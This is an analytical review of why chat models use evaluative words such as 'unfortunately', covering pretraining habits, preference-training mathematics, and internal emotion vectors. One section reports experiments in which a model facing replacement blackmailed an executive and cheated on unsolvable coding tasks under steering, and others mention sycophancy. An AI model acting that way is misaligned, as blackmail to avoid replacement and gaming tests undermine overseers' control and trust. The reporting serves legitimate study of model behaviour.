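To find the words that differed most between two models, Christian and colleagues needed a way to compare probabilities. One natural measure is the log-ratio, $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ is a word's probability in the first model and $q$ its probability in the second. It is justified in theory because, under the standard mathematics of preference training, it is proportional, apart from a constant, to the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Its weakness is that it gives high scores to some tokens that neither model would realistically write. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a log-ratio of 4.6.

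Their solution was to multiply the log-ratio by the word's average probability in the two models, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

For a word that rises from 2% to 5%:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 + 0.05) \times \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} = 0.035 \times 0.916 \approx 0.032$$

The junk token scores about 0.0000002. Swapping the two models changes only the score's sign. To check the method, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten ranked among the biggest gains by this score. In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored 0.50 and "Love" scored −0.39.

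Nobody appears to have applied this score to "unfortunately", but a researcher could. They could give the base and chat versions of one model the same factual questions, in a question-and-answer format that the base version can follow, and compare the probability that each assigns to "Unfortunately" as the first word. An average score near zero would suggest that the chat model kept a tendency from pretraining. A clearly positive score would mean that later training strengthened it, and a negative score that later training weakened it. The researcher would have to leave out refusals, as in a word count.

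Earlier research suggests looking at the start of an answer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked how base models ranked each token in their chat versions' answers. On average, 78% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92% were among its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the beginning. *Nudging* (2024) adds that base and chat versions disagree more where the base model is uncertain, as it often is about an opening word.

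The 78% figure could hide a change in evaluative words, even though it suggests that chat models differ little from their base models. If the probability of starting with "Unfortunately" rose from 2% to 5% while "About" remained the most likely first word, Lin and colleagues' method would record no change, although "Unfortunately" would begin two and a half times as many answers. The mixture-weighted score would reflect the increase.

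### When models use a word more or less than people do

The main objection to the copied-habit view is that copying should roughly preserve word frequencies, and chat models' writing often doesn't match human frequencies. GPT-4's essays never contained "unfortunately", while the students' essays on the same topics contained it ten times. Models also overuse some words. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared models' continuations of human texts with the real continuations. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. The base Llama models were closer to the human texts than their instruction-tuned versions were, as Milička and colleagues also found. So pretraining seems to reproduce human word frequencies fairly well, and something later seems to distort them.

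A defender of the view can reply that a chat model doesn't copy the average of all human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant resembles a customer-service agent, it will use "unfortunately" about as often as such agents do, which may be far more often than encyclopedias or student essays do. In the violinist example, later training would only have to raise the weight on tribute-like writing from 10% to about 25% for "Sadly" to go from 2% of answers to 5%. All of those uses would still come from human convention.

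*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) concludes that later training can amplify or suppress a tendency that the base model already has. In its comparison of essays on ten topics by two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruction-tuned version used none in 9,241. Four dashes are very little evidence, though. If both versions used them equally often, all four would still appear in the base version's essays about 5% of the time.

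The reply works better for "unfortunately" than for "camaraderie", since it's hard to think of any kind of human writing that uses "camaraderie" 100 times as often as usual. It also makes the view harder to test, because a defender with enough kinds of writing to choose from can match almost any frequency after the fact. To make a real prediction, the defender would have to name the kind of writing in advance, such as emails from librarians, and then show that the chatbot uses "unfortunately" at a similar rate and about similar facts. If later training determines which kind of writing the model imitates, copying explains where the word came from but not why it is common in the answers.

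It is also less clear whose habits recent models are copying. Milička and colleagues note that newer base models may have learned partly from text that other models wrote, and they compare the older davinci-002 to the fallout-free steel made before the first nuclear tests. A base model from 2026 that predicts "unfortunately" after bad news may have learned this partly from the text of earlier chatbots already trained on people's preferences.

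## The view that preference training rewards these words

The rewarded-wording view is an attempt to explain why a word like "unfortunately" became more or less common after pretraining, which copying does not explain. According to the strongest form of this view, raters slightly prefer answers that sound caring or positive, and preference training turns that preference into a general habit.

The argument starts with a rater choosing between two equally good answers. Both correctly say that a museum has closed, but one adds "unfortunately", so the rater may choose based on tone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that routine factual answers give raters little basis for a real preference, yet raters still have to rate them. They also note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. If some raters reward sympathy and the rest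 are indifferent, the average score favours sympathy.

This view also requires the tone to spread to answers where it has no use. Users may welcome sympathy when they ask about a cancelled flight or a diagnosis. A reward model trained on such conversations may also give higher scores to sympathetic answers about a Swiss referendum, and the chat model will then learn to write them, even if nobody involved wanted it to express opinions about Swiss voters.

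### How a small advantage changes a word's frequency

Reinforcement learning doesn't simply push a model towards the highest-scoring answer. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, give the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

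Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

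Suppose that 2% of the earlier model's answers to a question open with "Unfortunately", and that each of these scores higher than the other answers by exactly $\beta$. Their scaled advantage is then 1, and training multiplies their weight by $e$, or about 2.72:

$$P(\text{Unfortunately}) = \frac{0.02 \times e}{0.02 \times e + 0.98} = \frac{0.0544}{1.0344} \approx 0.053$$

The word now opens about 5.3% of answers. Put another way, its log-odds rise by the scaled advantage.

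The preference behind this change can be tiny. Krasitskii and colleagues trained models with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.1, a scaled advantage of 1 is a gap of 0.1 in the raw score. Under the formula that turns score gaps into choices, raters would pick the "Unfortunately" answer 52.5% of the time, a preference no individual rater would notice. With the same raters, 13% of answers would open with the word at a $\beta$ of 0.05, and 3.3% at 0.2.

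Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so these figures show the effect a preference could have if training fully exploited it. By the same formula, if raters pick the answer with "Unfortunately" only 47.5% of the time, the word falls from 2% to about 0.7% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Preference training can therefore add or remove evaluative words, depending on whether answers containing them score higher or lower.

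### Which words reward models score highly

Christian and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how reward models score single words. They had ten models score every token as a one-word answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They then compared the scores with two word lists that psychologists use. One labels words positive or negative, and the other, AFINN-111, rates them from −5 to +5.

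Positive words scored higher than negative ones on both lists. In eight of the ten models, the gap in scores between strongly and mildly positive words was also larger than the gap between strongly and mildly negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and the larger gap tended to be among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this.

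The reversal counts against the idea that reward models simply score cheerful words higher. "Love" is a good answer to the first question and a bad one to the second, so a reward model that interpreted both questions correctly would produce much the same pattern. The result could still support the rewarded-wording view. If reward models give higher scores to words that match the mood of the question, they may favour "tragically" in an answer about an earthquake. The study didn't test this.

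These one-word answers are very different from explanations that contain an evaluative adverb, partly because the prompts asked for a judgement. In an explanation, "unfortunately" may be one word in a hundred, and the score will depend much more on whether the other 99 are correct and useful. Also, a chat model would never write most of the tokens that the reward models scored in reply, so differences between their scores have little effect on training.

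A side finding may matter more for adverbs. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in answers to the "worst thing" question this held for eight of the ten models even after Christian and colleagues allowed for sentiment. If the bias extends to whole answers, it would favour "unfortunately" over "lamentably", whatever raters think of either. Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, which would make it partly a copied habit. (The reward models' inherited preferences for "freedom" or "love" raise the same difficulty.)

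### Overused words and the people who rate them

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) is the best-known attempt to link particular words to raters' preferences. Juzek and Ward first looked for words that the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B used more often than the base version. Each version wrote more than two million words continuing 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the chat version, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the chat version used significantly more than the base version, it also used 813 more than the human authors did.

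Some of the affected words are evaluative. Juzek and Ward checked 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI writing, and 28 of them were more common in the chat version. The 32 include "commendable", "crucial", "groundbreaking", "invaluable", "noteworthy" and "pivotal", so at least two of these six must be among the 28. All six express approval or importance, as did most of GPT-4's attitude markers in the essay study.

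Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They had the chat version write many abstracts from the same keywords and chose 30 pairs of abstracts that were similar in length, but where one contained far more of the favoured words. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding inattentive participants, they found that people chose the abstract with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

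By the formula above, a preference of this size could more than double a rare word's frequency. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the main test suggests, because that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, which estimated the preference at 0.524. They tested this estimate against zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, an even split. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

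"Nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. It had the largest rise of any word, but when the word-heavy abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. If the raters who shaped Llama shared this preference, preference training should have made "nuanced" rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" does to many readers. That could reconcile the result with the theory if the raters who trained Llama did not yet associate "nuanced" with chatbots, but nobody has shown this.

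The comparison between base and chat versions also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning, because the chat version had been through both. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning isn't known to cause overuse, but the study that found GPT-4o overusing "camaraderie" doesn't separate the two stages either. In that study, instruction-tuned models used participle clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people, while base Llama models stayed close to human rates. Results for words that show stance were mixed. The two GPT-4o models used more downtoners ("barely", "nearly") than people did, but every Llama model used fewer, including the base versions, so later training can't be the whole reason for Llama's low rate. The study counted 66 grammatical and lexical features but didn't treat evaluative adverbs as a separate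 category.

Later work has found more overused words but hasn't settled the cause. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news texts with the human originals. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a verb meaning "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Copying from news writing in each language separately would be a hard way to explain this, though the model could have carried habits over from English. Few of the ten most overused Spanish content words are evaluative. The main exception is "imborrable" (indelible), which the model used 68 times and the human writers never used. The comparison didn't include a base model, so it can't show which stage of training caused the overuse.

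The direction of the effect also seems to vary by developer. *The Last Fingerprint* reports that one of OpenAI's models used 14 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Llama's chat version used none. It attributes the difference to different preference training, but without OpenAI's base model it can't establish how often that model used em dashes before the training. Wu and colleagues, reviewing an earlier study by Juzek and Ward, also consider the mechanism unsettled.

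### A phrase that scores well where nothing calls for it

None of this shows that a tone can spread to places where it has no use. The closest evidence concerns a different habit, the contrast "not X, but Y", which many readers now associate with chatbots. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that if preference training can make a model overuse single words, it can also make it overuse a whole construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Mandarin.

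They first asked whether each use was needed. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU to no effect. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the sentence corrects a mistake nobody made. Of 307 uses by five commercial models, only 1.3% were wrong or misleading, but 52.8% were unneeded. In a small sample of 33 human uses, a third were unneeded. The models also used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. An unneeded contrast resembles leakage because it is accurate but adds something the reader didn't ask for.

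Peng and colleagues then made minimal edits to the answers and had two language models choose between the original and a version that kept only Y. For contrasts that nothing in the context called for, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.52. Scores for needed and uncalled-for contrasts differed by 0.005 or less in every comparison, so neither judge's preference depended on whether the contrast was needed. This is the most important result for the rewarded-wording view, because a chat model trained on such judgements would learn to use the construction everywhere.

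Some of the preference may be for length, since deleting X also shortens the answer and language models that act as judges tend to favour longer ones. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in another version of the edit, which reordered the contrast as "Y, not X", and tested it with five reward models. Where the contrast was unneeded, three of them preferred the original order in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties, one preferred it more weakly and one preferred the reordered version. This shows that reward models can favour a wording for its own sake, but not that they favour adding a contrast. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also labelled which contrasts were needed, so it wasn't independent of the labels, though the researchers audited them afterwards.

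In open-weight models, both instruction tuning and preference training tended to make the construction more common. This weakens Juzek and Ward's assumption that instruction tuning contributes little to overuse. The example answers for instruction tuning may reflect the habits of the people or models that wrote them, and a chat model can pick up these habits before preference training begins.

Nobody appears to have run the same test on "unfortunately", although the edit would be easier because it only involves deleting one word, which hardly changes the answer's length.

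### Raters who prefer a plainer tone

The rewarded-wording view needs raters to like a caring tone, and several large collections of ratings suggest that they mostly don't. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human an answer sounds by asking GPT-2, an early language model, who was more likely to have said it:

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"He said" or "She said"} + s)}{P(\text{"It said"} + s)}$$

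"Hello!" scores above zero because people say it more often than things do, and a line of computer code scores below zero. A similar score for warmth compares speakers such as "friend" and "idol" with others such as "stranger" and "dictator".

Across five collections of human and AI preferences, the preferred answers sounded less human and less warm than the rejected ones. The differences were small, at most about 4%. Greetings may be an exception, because the preferred replies to them sounded about 3% more human, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

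Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 randomly chosen pairs of preferred and rejected answers, only as a baseline for their own method, which selects pairs that favour a less human tone. Even the baseline model sounded less human after this training. This is close to a direct test of the rewarded-wording view, and the result goes against it.

However, the ratings may reflect quality more than tone. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the plainer answer often comes from a stronger model, such as GPT-4 rather than Falcon 40B. In another example, the rejected answer to "how old are you?" is "i am 30 years old", which is false as well as human-sounding. When Cheng and colleagues showed people answers from Llama and from a version trained to sound less human, people preferred the plainer version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to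 chance.

In that study's comments, some people liked the original model for being "friendly" and "personable", but another wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". A chatbot that says "unfortunately" might likewise please some users and annoy others. A single reward score would record only the average of their reactions, which can be misleading.

People seem to respond differently when the evaluation is about them. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*, in which people preferred and trusted assistants that endorsed their behaviour in personal conflicts. Telling users they were right to be angry is very different from calling a referendum result unfortunate, but a reward model could learn from such preferences to favour agreeable language in general.

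### Preference training that removes evaluative words

Krasitskii and colleagues report that preference training made summaries more neutral. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise emotional Reddit posts and news articles, then measured how widely the summaries' sentiment scores varied. At the middle setting of $\beta$, reinforcement learning reduced the variance from 0.210 to 0.121. Training directly on preference pairs reduced it by 20–33%. They describe the change as replacing a phrase like "deeply concerning" with a plain statement of fact.

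Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries found the preference-trained ones more neutral. Lower variance alone doesn't prove this, because variance would also fall if every summary became mildly cheerful.

The results are hard to reconcile with the formula for preference training. A higher $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the earlier model more heavily, so the summaries should have stayed closer to where they started. Instead, the variance fell further at each step, to 0.184, 0.121 and 0.073. The settings may be mislabelled, or something other than the reward may have caused the change. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is better evidence that summaries can be neutral after preference training than that raters' preferences made them neutral.

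The Reddit author was concerned, so a summary that leaves this out loses information. In a factual answer, however, the same tendency would remove judgements that nobody asked for.

### What ratings reward besides tone

Preference training could also make evaluative words more common without anyone preferring them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. Length had the strongest association with ratings, and an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher.

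If preference training rewarded longer answers, "unfortunately" would appear in more of them even if the model used the word no more often per word written. At one use in every 2,000 words, it would appear in about 5% of 100-word answers and 14% of 300-word answers.

Refusals may have the opposite effect. Answers scored 2.1 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusal language, and refusals often begin with "Unfortunately". A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to give lower scores to answers that contain the word, even where it introduces a useful fact. That might help explain why GPT-4 never used the word in its essays. But ratings that focus on safety often favour refusals, so the effect could differ between developers.

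Chen and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about any study that measures tone by computer. They designed seven text measures to match qualities that people had said they valued, then checked them against people's descriptions of the answers. Only two, for coherence and for variety of viewpoints, were clearly related to the intended quality. The number of caution phrases, for example, was almost unrelated to whether people considered an answer safe. The scores that Cheng and colleagues used were more reliable, and broadly agreed with the judgements of four annotators. However, those annotators were students familiar with the project and may not have read the answers as ordinary raters do.

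### Written instructions on tone

Raters rely on written guidelines as well as their own taste. Christian and colleagues explain that developers write these guidelines and raters interpret them. Language models that stand in for raters also follow written criteria. A sentence in a guideline can therefore influence thousands of comparisons, and a developer that asks for warmth may get more sympathetic wording even if most users don't feel strongly about it.

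Most of the published statements that Wu and colleagues collected are warnings against too much warmth. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly validating, and acknowledged that its standard evaluations and preference signals had missed the problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition as sycophancy. On an automated audit scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor 1.77. In its model cards, Google assesses tone in refusals.

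These statements concern how a model treats the user, not whether it judges the facts. "Contrition" comes closest, since it could cover an apologetic "unfortunately" in a refusal, but it hardly applies to "sadly" in an answer about an extinct frog. Instructions about political neutrality, such as Anthropic's request for neutral terminology, are more relevant to loaded nouns and to regret about an election. If such instructions work, evaluative words should be rarer in answers about elections than in answers about extinct animals, even when human writers use them equally often for both.

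## The view that these words express something inside the model

Copying and reward explain how training could make a word like "sadly" more likely. The disposition view holds that something inside the trained model represents a fact as bad, and that this makes the model write "sadly" when it states the fact. The same internal state would also have to shape other things the model does, such as which consequences of the fact it mentions. If so, the word is evidence about that state, however the model learned to use it. Similarly, nurses learn from colleagues to say "unfortunately" when they give bad news, and patients may rate them higher for it, but the word still shows which results a nurse considers bad.

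How much the word reveals depends on how often the model uses it without the state. Suppose the state is active in 10% of answers, and the model writes "sadly" in 20% of those answers and 1% of the others. When "sadly" appears, the probability that the state is active is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.020}{0.029} \approx 0.69$$

If preference training has made "sadly" so common that it also appears in 10% of the other answers, the probability drops to about 0.18. So the more raters have rewarded a word for its own sake, the weaker it is as evidence about the model's internal state.

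### How researchers find an emotion vector

The main evidence is Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and physical sensations.

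The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token at each layer (a layer is one of the model's successive processing steps). For each emotion $e$, they averaged the activity over its stories to get $\bar{h}_e$, skipping the first 49 tokens of each story, and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{h}_k$$

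The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as being fiction. A second step removes the main patterns of variation found in a set of emotionless dialogues. The result is the emotion vector, which is active at a token to the extent that the model's activity there points in the same direction.

To validate the vectors, the researchers searched a large collection of other documents and found that each vector was most active on text that illustrated its emotion. They also varied only the dose in a prompt where a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user sounded equally happy in both cases. The vectors therefore respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

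The paper's token lists are more relevant to leakage. For 12 of the vectors, they show the five tokens that each vector makes most likely and the five it makes least likely. Neither "unfortunately" nor "sadly" appears, even for the "sad" vector. Every listed adverb that can comment on a whole statement is one that a vector makes less likely. For example, the "guilty" vector reduces the probability of "surprisingly", and the "loving" vector reduces the probability of "presumably" and "allegedly". A list of five can't rule out a smaller effect on "sadly", but the tokens that the vectors make most likely are mostly words associated with emotions.

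### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues asked a model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank higher ($r = 0.71$), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rank lower ($r = -0.74$). The researchers then steered the model by adding one of these vectors to its internal activity while it read an option. Adding "blissful" raised the option's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and 15% of the time after the "hostile" decrease.

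These shifts may not show a change in what the model prefers. The researchers steered the words that described the activity, so they may have changed what the activity seemed to be. With "blissful" steering, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity".

Steering also affected misbehaviour. In one test, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of trials without steering, 72% with a small amount of "desperate" added and none with "calm" added. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is positive or negative. In programming tasks with no honest solution, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" subtracted to about 70% with it added. In one example, the model cheated under "desperate"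 steering without any sign of emotion in its text, so a neutral tone doesn't show that such a state is absent.

The closest result to leakage is in an appendix. The researchers asked the model to describe what it's like to explain complex scientific concepts in simple terms. Without steering, it gave a plain definition. When they steered it slightly towards "blissful", it called this "a wonderful activity", while steering it equally towards "hostile" changed almost nothing. So a vector can add an evaluative adjective to an ordinary explanation, although asking "what it's like" partly invites one. However, when they steered the model strongly towards "sad" and asked "What just happened?", it replied that it couldn't answer and used no word of regret, though chatbots often begin such replies with "Unfortunately". The paper gives only one answer for each setting, so neither example is strong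 evidence.

The researchers also compared the finished model with its base version. Later training increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "sad" just before the model's reply, and reduced the activity of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts ($r = 0.90$). If more activity in the gloomier vectors makes "unfortunately" more likely, later training could have made the word more common even in answers to neutral questions. But the researchers measured activity, not word use, and assumed that each vector means the same thing in both versions.

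### Whose emotion the model represents

A novelist can represent a character's grief without grieving. An active "sad" vector may likewise represent the sadness of a character or a user, or it may be part of how the model prepares its own reply.

To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which a suitable reply would express a different emotion from the user's. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message barely correlated with their activity just before the reply ($r = 0.11$). Activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional content better ($r = 0.87$) than activity at the end of the message did ($r = 0.59$). The vectors therefore mostly reflect the emotion of whoever is speaking. In one prompt, which resembles a factual exchange, the user has just learned that honey never spoils and asks what the model thinks.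 The reply calls this a fact that "sounds too wild to be true", which isn't leakage, because the user asked for a view.

The model also has separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The researchers got much the same directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so they found nothing specific to the assistant. They also found no lasting mood. They trained a classifier to detect emotions that a speaker had but didn't express. It worked on dialogues like its training dialogues, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content.

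On this evidence, "sadly" in an answer could reflect a brief state around that sentence, but probably not a mood that lasts through the conversation. If so, a disposition would be a tendency to enter that state whenever similar facts come up.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that emotion representations produce. Their study is strong evidence that the model represents emotions. It is also good evidence that these representations can shape the assistant's own behaviour, which is a reaction in the functional sense. As they stress, the study doesn't show that the model feels anything.

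### Replications on open models

Anthropic didn't release its code or stories, so other researchers rebuilt the method from the paper's description. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write 205,200 new stories and ran them through a base model. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two small chat models and only nine stories per emotion. *Gemotions*, an informal replication, also repeated the blackmail test.

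In the original study, the main difference among the 171 vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The correlations below show how closely each model's main axis matches human ratings of pleasantness.

| Study | Model | Correlation | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | Changed choices and misbehaviour |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | Not tested |
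| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | Up to 0.76 | Not tested |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Up to 0.83 | Not tested |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | Not reported | Blackmail in 82–91% of trials (86% without steering) |

The pleasantness axis isn't unique to Claude, and Hollowell's result shows it can exist before a model is trained as an assistant. But the axis is fairly easy to find. Hollowell got a correlation of 0.48 from Gemma's token embeddings alone, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context.

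The effect on behaviour has much less support. *Gemotions* presents its blackmail rates as proof that the vectors influence behaviour, but with 100 trials per condition, a gap as large as that between 82% and 91% would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Steering does seem to change tone in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced fluent, happier text, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

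### Good news, bad news and anchor words

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, studied valence in three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The prompts came in sets of three. In one set, the user has been accepted into a dream PhD program, has been rejected from it or has just received an email about it. Venkatesh took the probability $p(w)$ that the model's next token would be $w$, and compared a set of positive anchor words, $P$, with a set of negative ones, $N$:

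$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{w \in P} \ln p(w) \; - \; \operatorname{mean}_{w \in N} \ln p(w)$$

Compared with the neutral prompt, good news raised this score by an average of 2.66 to 6.27, depending on the model, and bad news lowered it by 3.39 to 9.45. A rise of 2.66 means the positive anchors became about 14 times more likely relative to the negative ones.

In 69–85% of the sets, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it. Venkatesh compares this with a chance rate of 50%, but if each direction were random and independent of the other, both would match the news only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than the paper suggests. It shows that the models respond to more than the topic, though they may be responding only to single words such as "rejected".

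Venkatesh then ran each neutral prompt again, replacing the activity at one layer with activity from the good-news or bad-news version. Good news had the largest effect 53–66% of the way through the layers, and bad news at 14–27%. Venkatesh concludes that models process bad news earlier.

That conclusion is doubtful. The paper defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum" change in score, but bad news should lower the score. If the program picked the highest value instead of the largest fall, it chose layers where the replacement had little effect, and these could easily be early ones. The steering results don't remove the doubt, because adding the good-news direction raised the score for 92–100% of neutral prompts but the effect of the bad-news direction varied between models.

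Venkatesh also warns that the score depends on the choice of anchors. Most of the default negative anchors are flat words, such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", so a low score may only mean that the reply was indifferent. An alternative set includes "unfortunately" and "sadly" among its negative anchors and words like "great" among its positive ones. Bad news lowered the largest model's score by 20.19 with this set, against 9.16 with the default set. The rankings of prompts by strength of effect were only moderately similar between the two sets (rank correlations of 0.47–0.75).

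The score also falls when "great" becomes less likely, so even the fall of 20.19 doesn't show that "unfortunately" became more likely. The score also gives full weight to words the model would almost never write, which is the weakness of the plain log-ratio. Venkatesh left out anchors that a model splits into several tokens, so the score may not include "unfortunately" for every model.

### What would follow for "unfortunately"

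Suppose a user asks what happened to a local museum, and the model answers, "Unfortunately, it closed in 2019." On the disposition view, the model represents the closure as bad, which makes it more likely to say "unfortunately." The same representation might also make the model more likely to mention a campaign to reopen the museum than the money the city saved.

If the first word of "Unfortunately, it closed in 2019" expresses something inside the model, the model would have to represent the closure as bad before writing that it happened. That is plausible, since emotion vectors measured just before a reply predict its tone. In "It closed in 2019, sadly", the model could instead form that representation in response to what it has just written.

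Neither study is known to have tested whether an internal state makes "unfortunately" more likely in a factual answer and also changes the rest of the answer. In Venkatesh's prompts, the user shares good or bad personal news, whereas here the user asks a neutral question and the bad news is in the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues included factual questions only in their emotionless dialogues, where the instructions prohibited emotional language.

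### Modelling the reader or the situation

Even if such a state exists, it may represent the reader's disappointment or a genre's conventions rather than a judgement of the fact. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. The researchers had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences, including specialists and children. In one example, a restaurant changes a reservation time and explains the change either well or badly.

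In all three models tested, the average difference between how the model represented good and bad outcomes had nearly the same direction across tones and audiences. This counts against the idea that the models represent only the reader or the genre. But in individual cases, this shared direction accounted for just 17–30% of the difference (measured as squared length). The rest depended partly on tone and audience, and presumably partly on the particular event. Du and colleagues could also steer Llama's tone, and 98.7% of the texts kept the same good or bad outcome.

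However, the study's audiences differed in age and expertise but not in what they stood to gain or lose, so it can't separate "bad" from "bad for this reader". If the state represents the reader's likely disappointment, "unfortunately" is still a sign of something inside the model, namely an expectation about the reader. The word would then express sympathy and reveal little about the model's own view of the museum.

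In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that emotion vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People use desperate language when they are running out of options, so a "desperate" vector could just detect that options are running out. Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing to prove a theorem and fell once it settled on a trivial approach. Activation of the "satisfied" vector then rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to explain as an emotion, but a person who believed the proof was right would also be satisfied.

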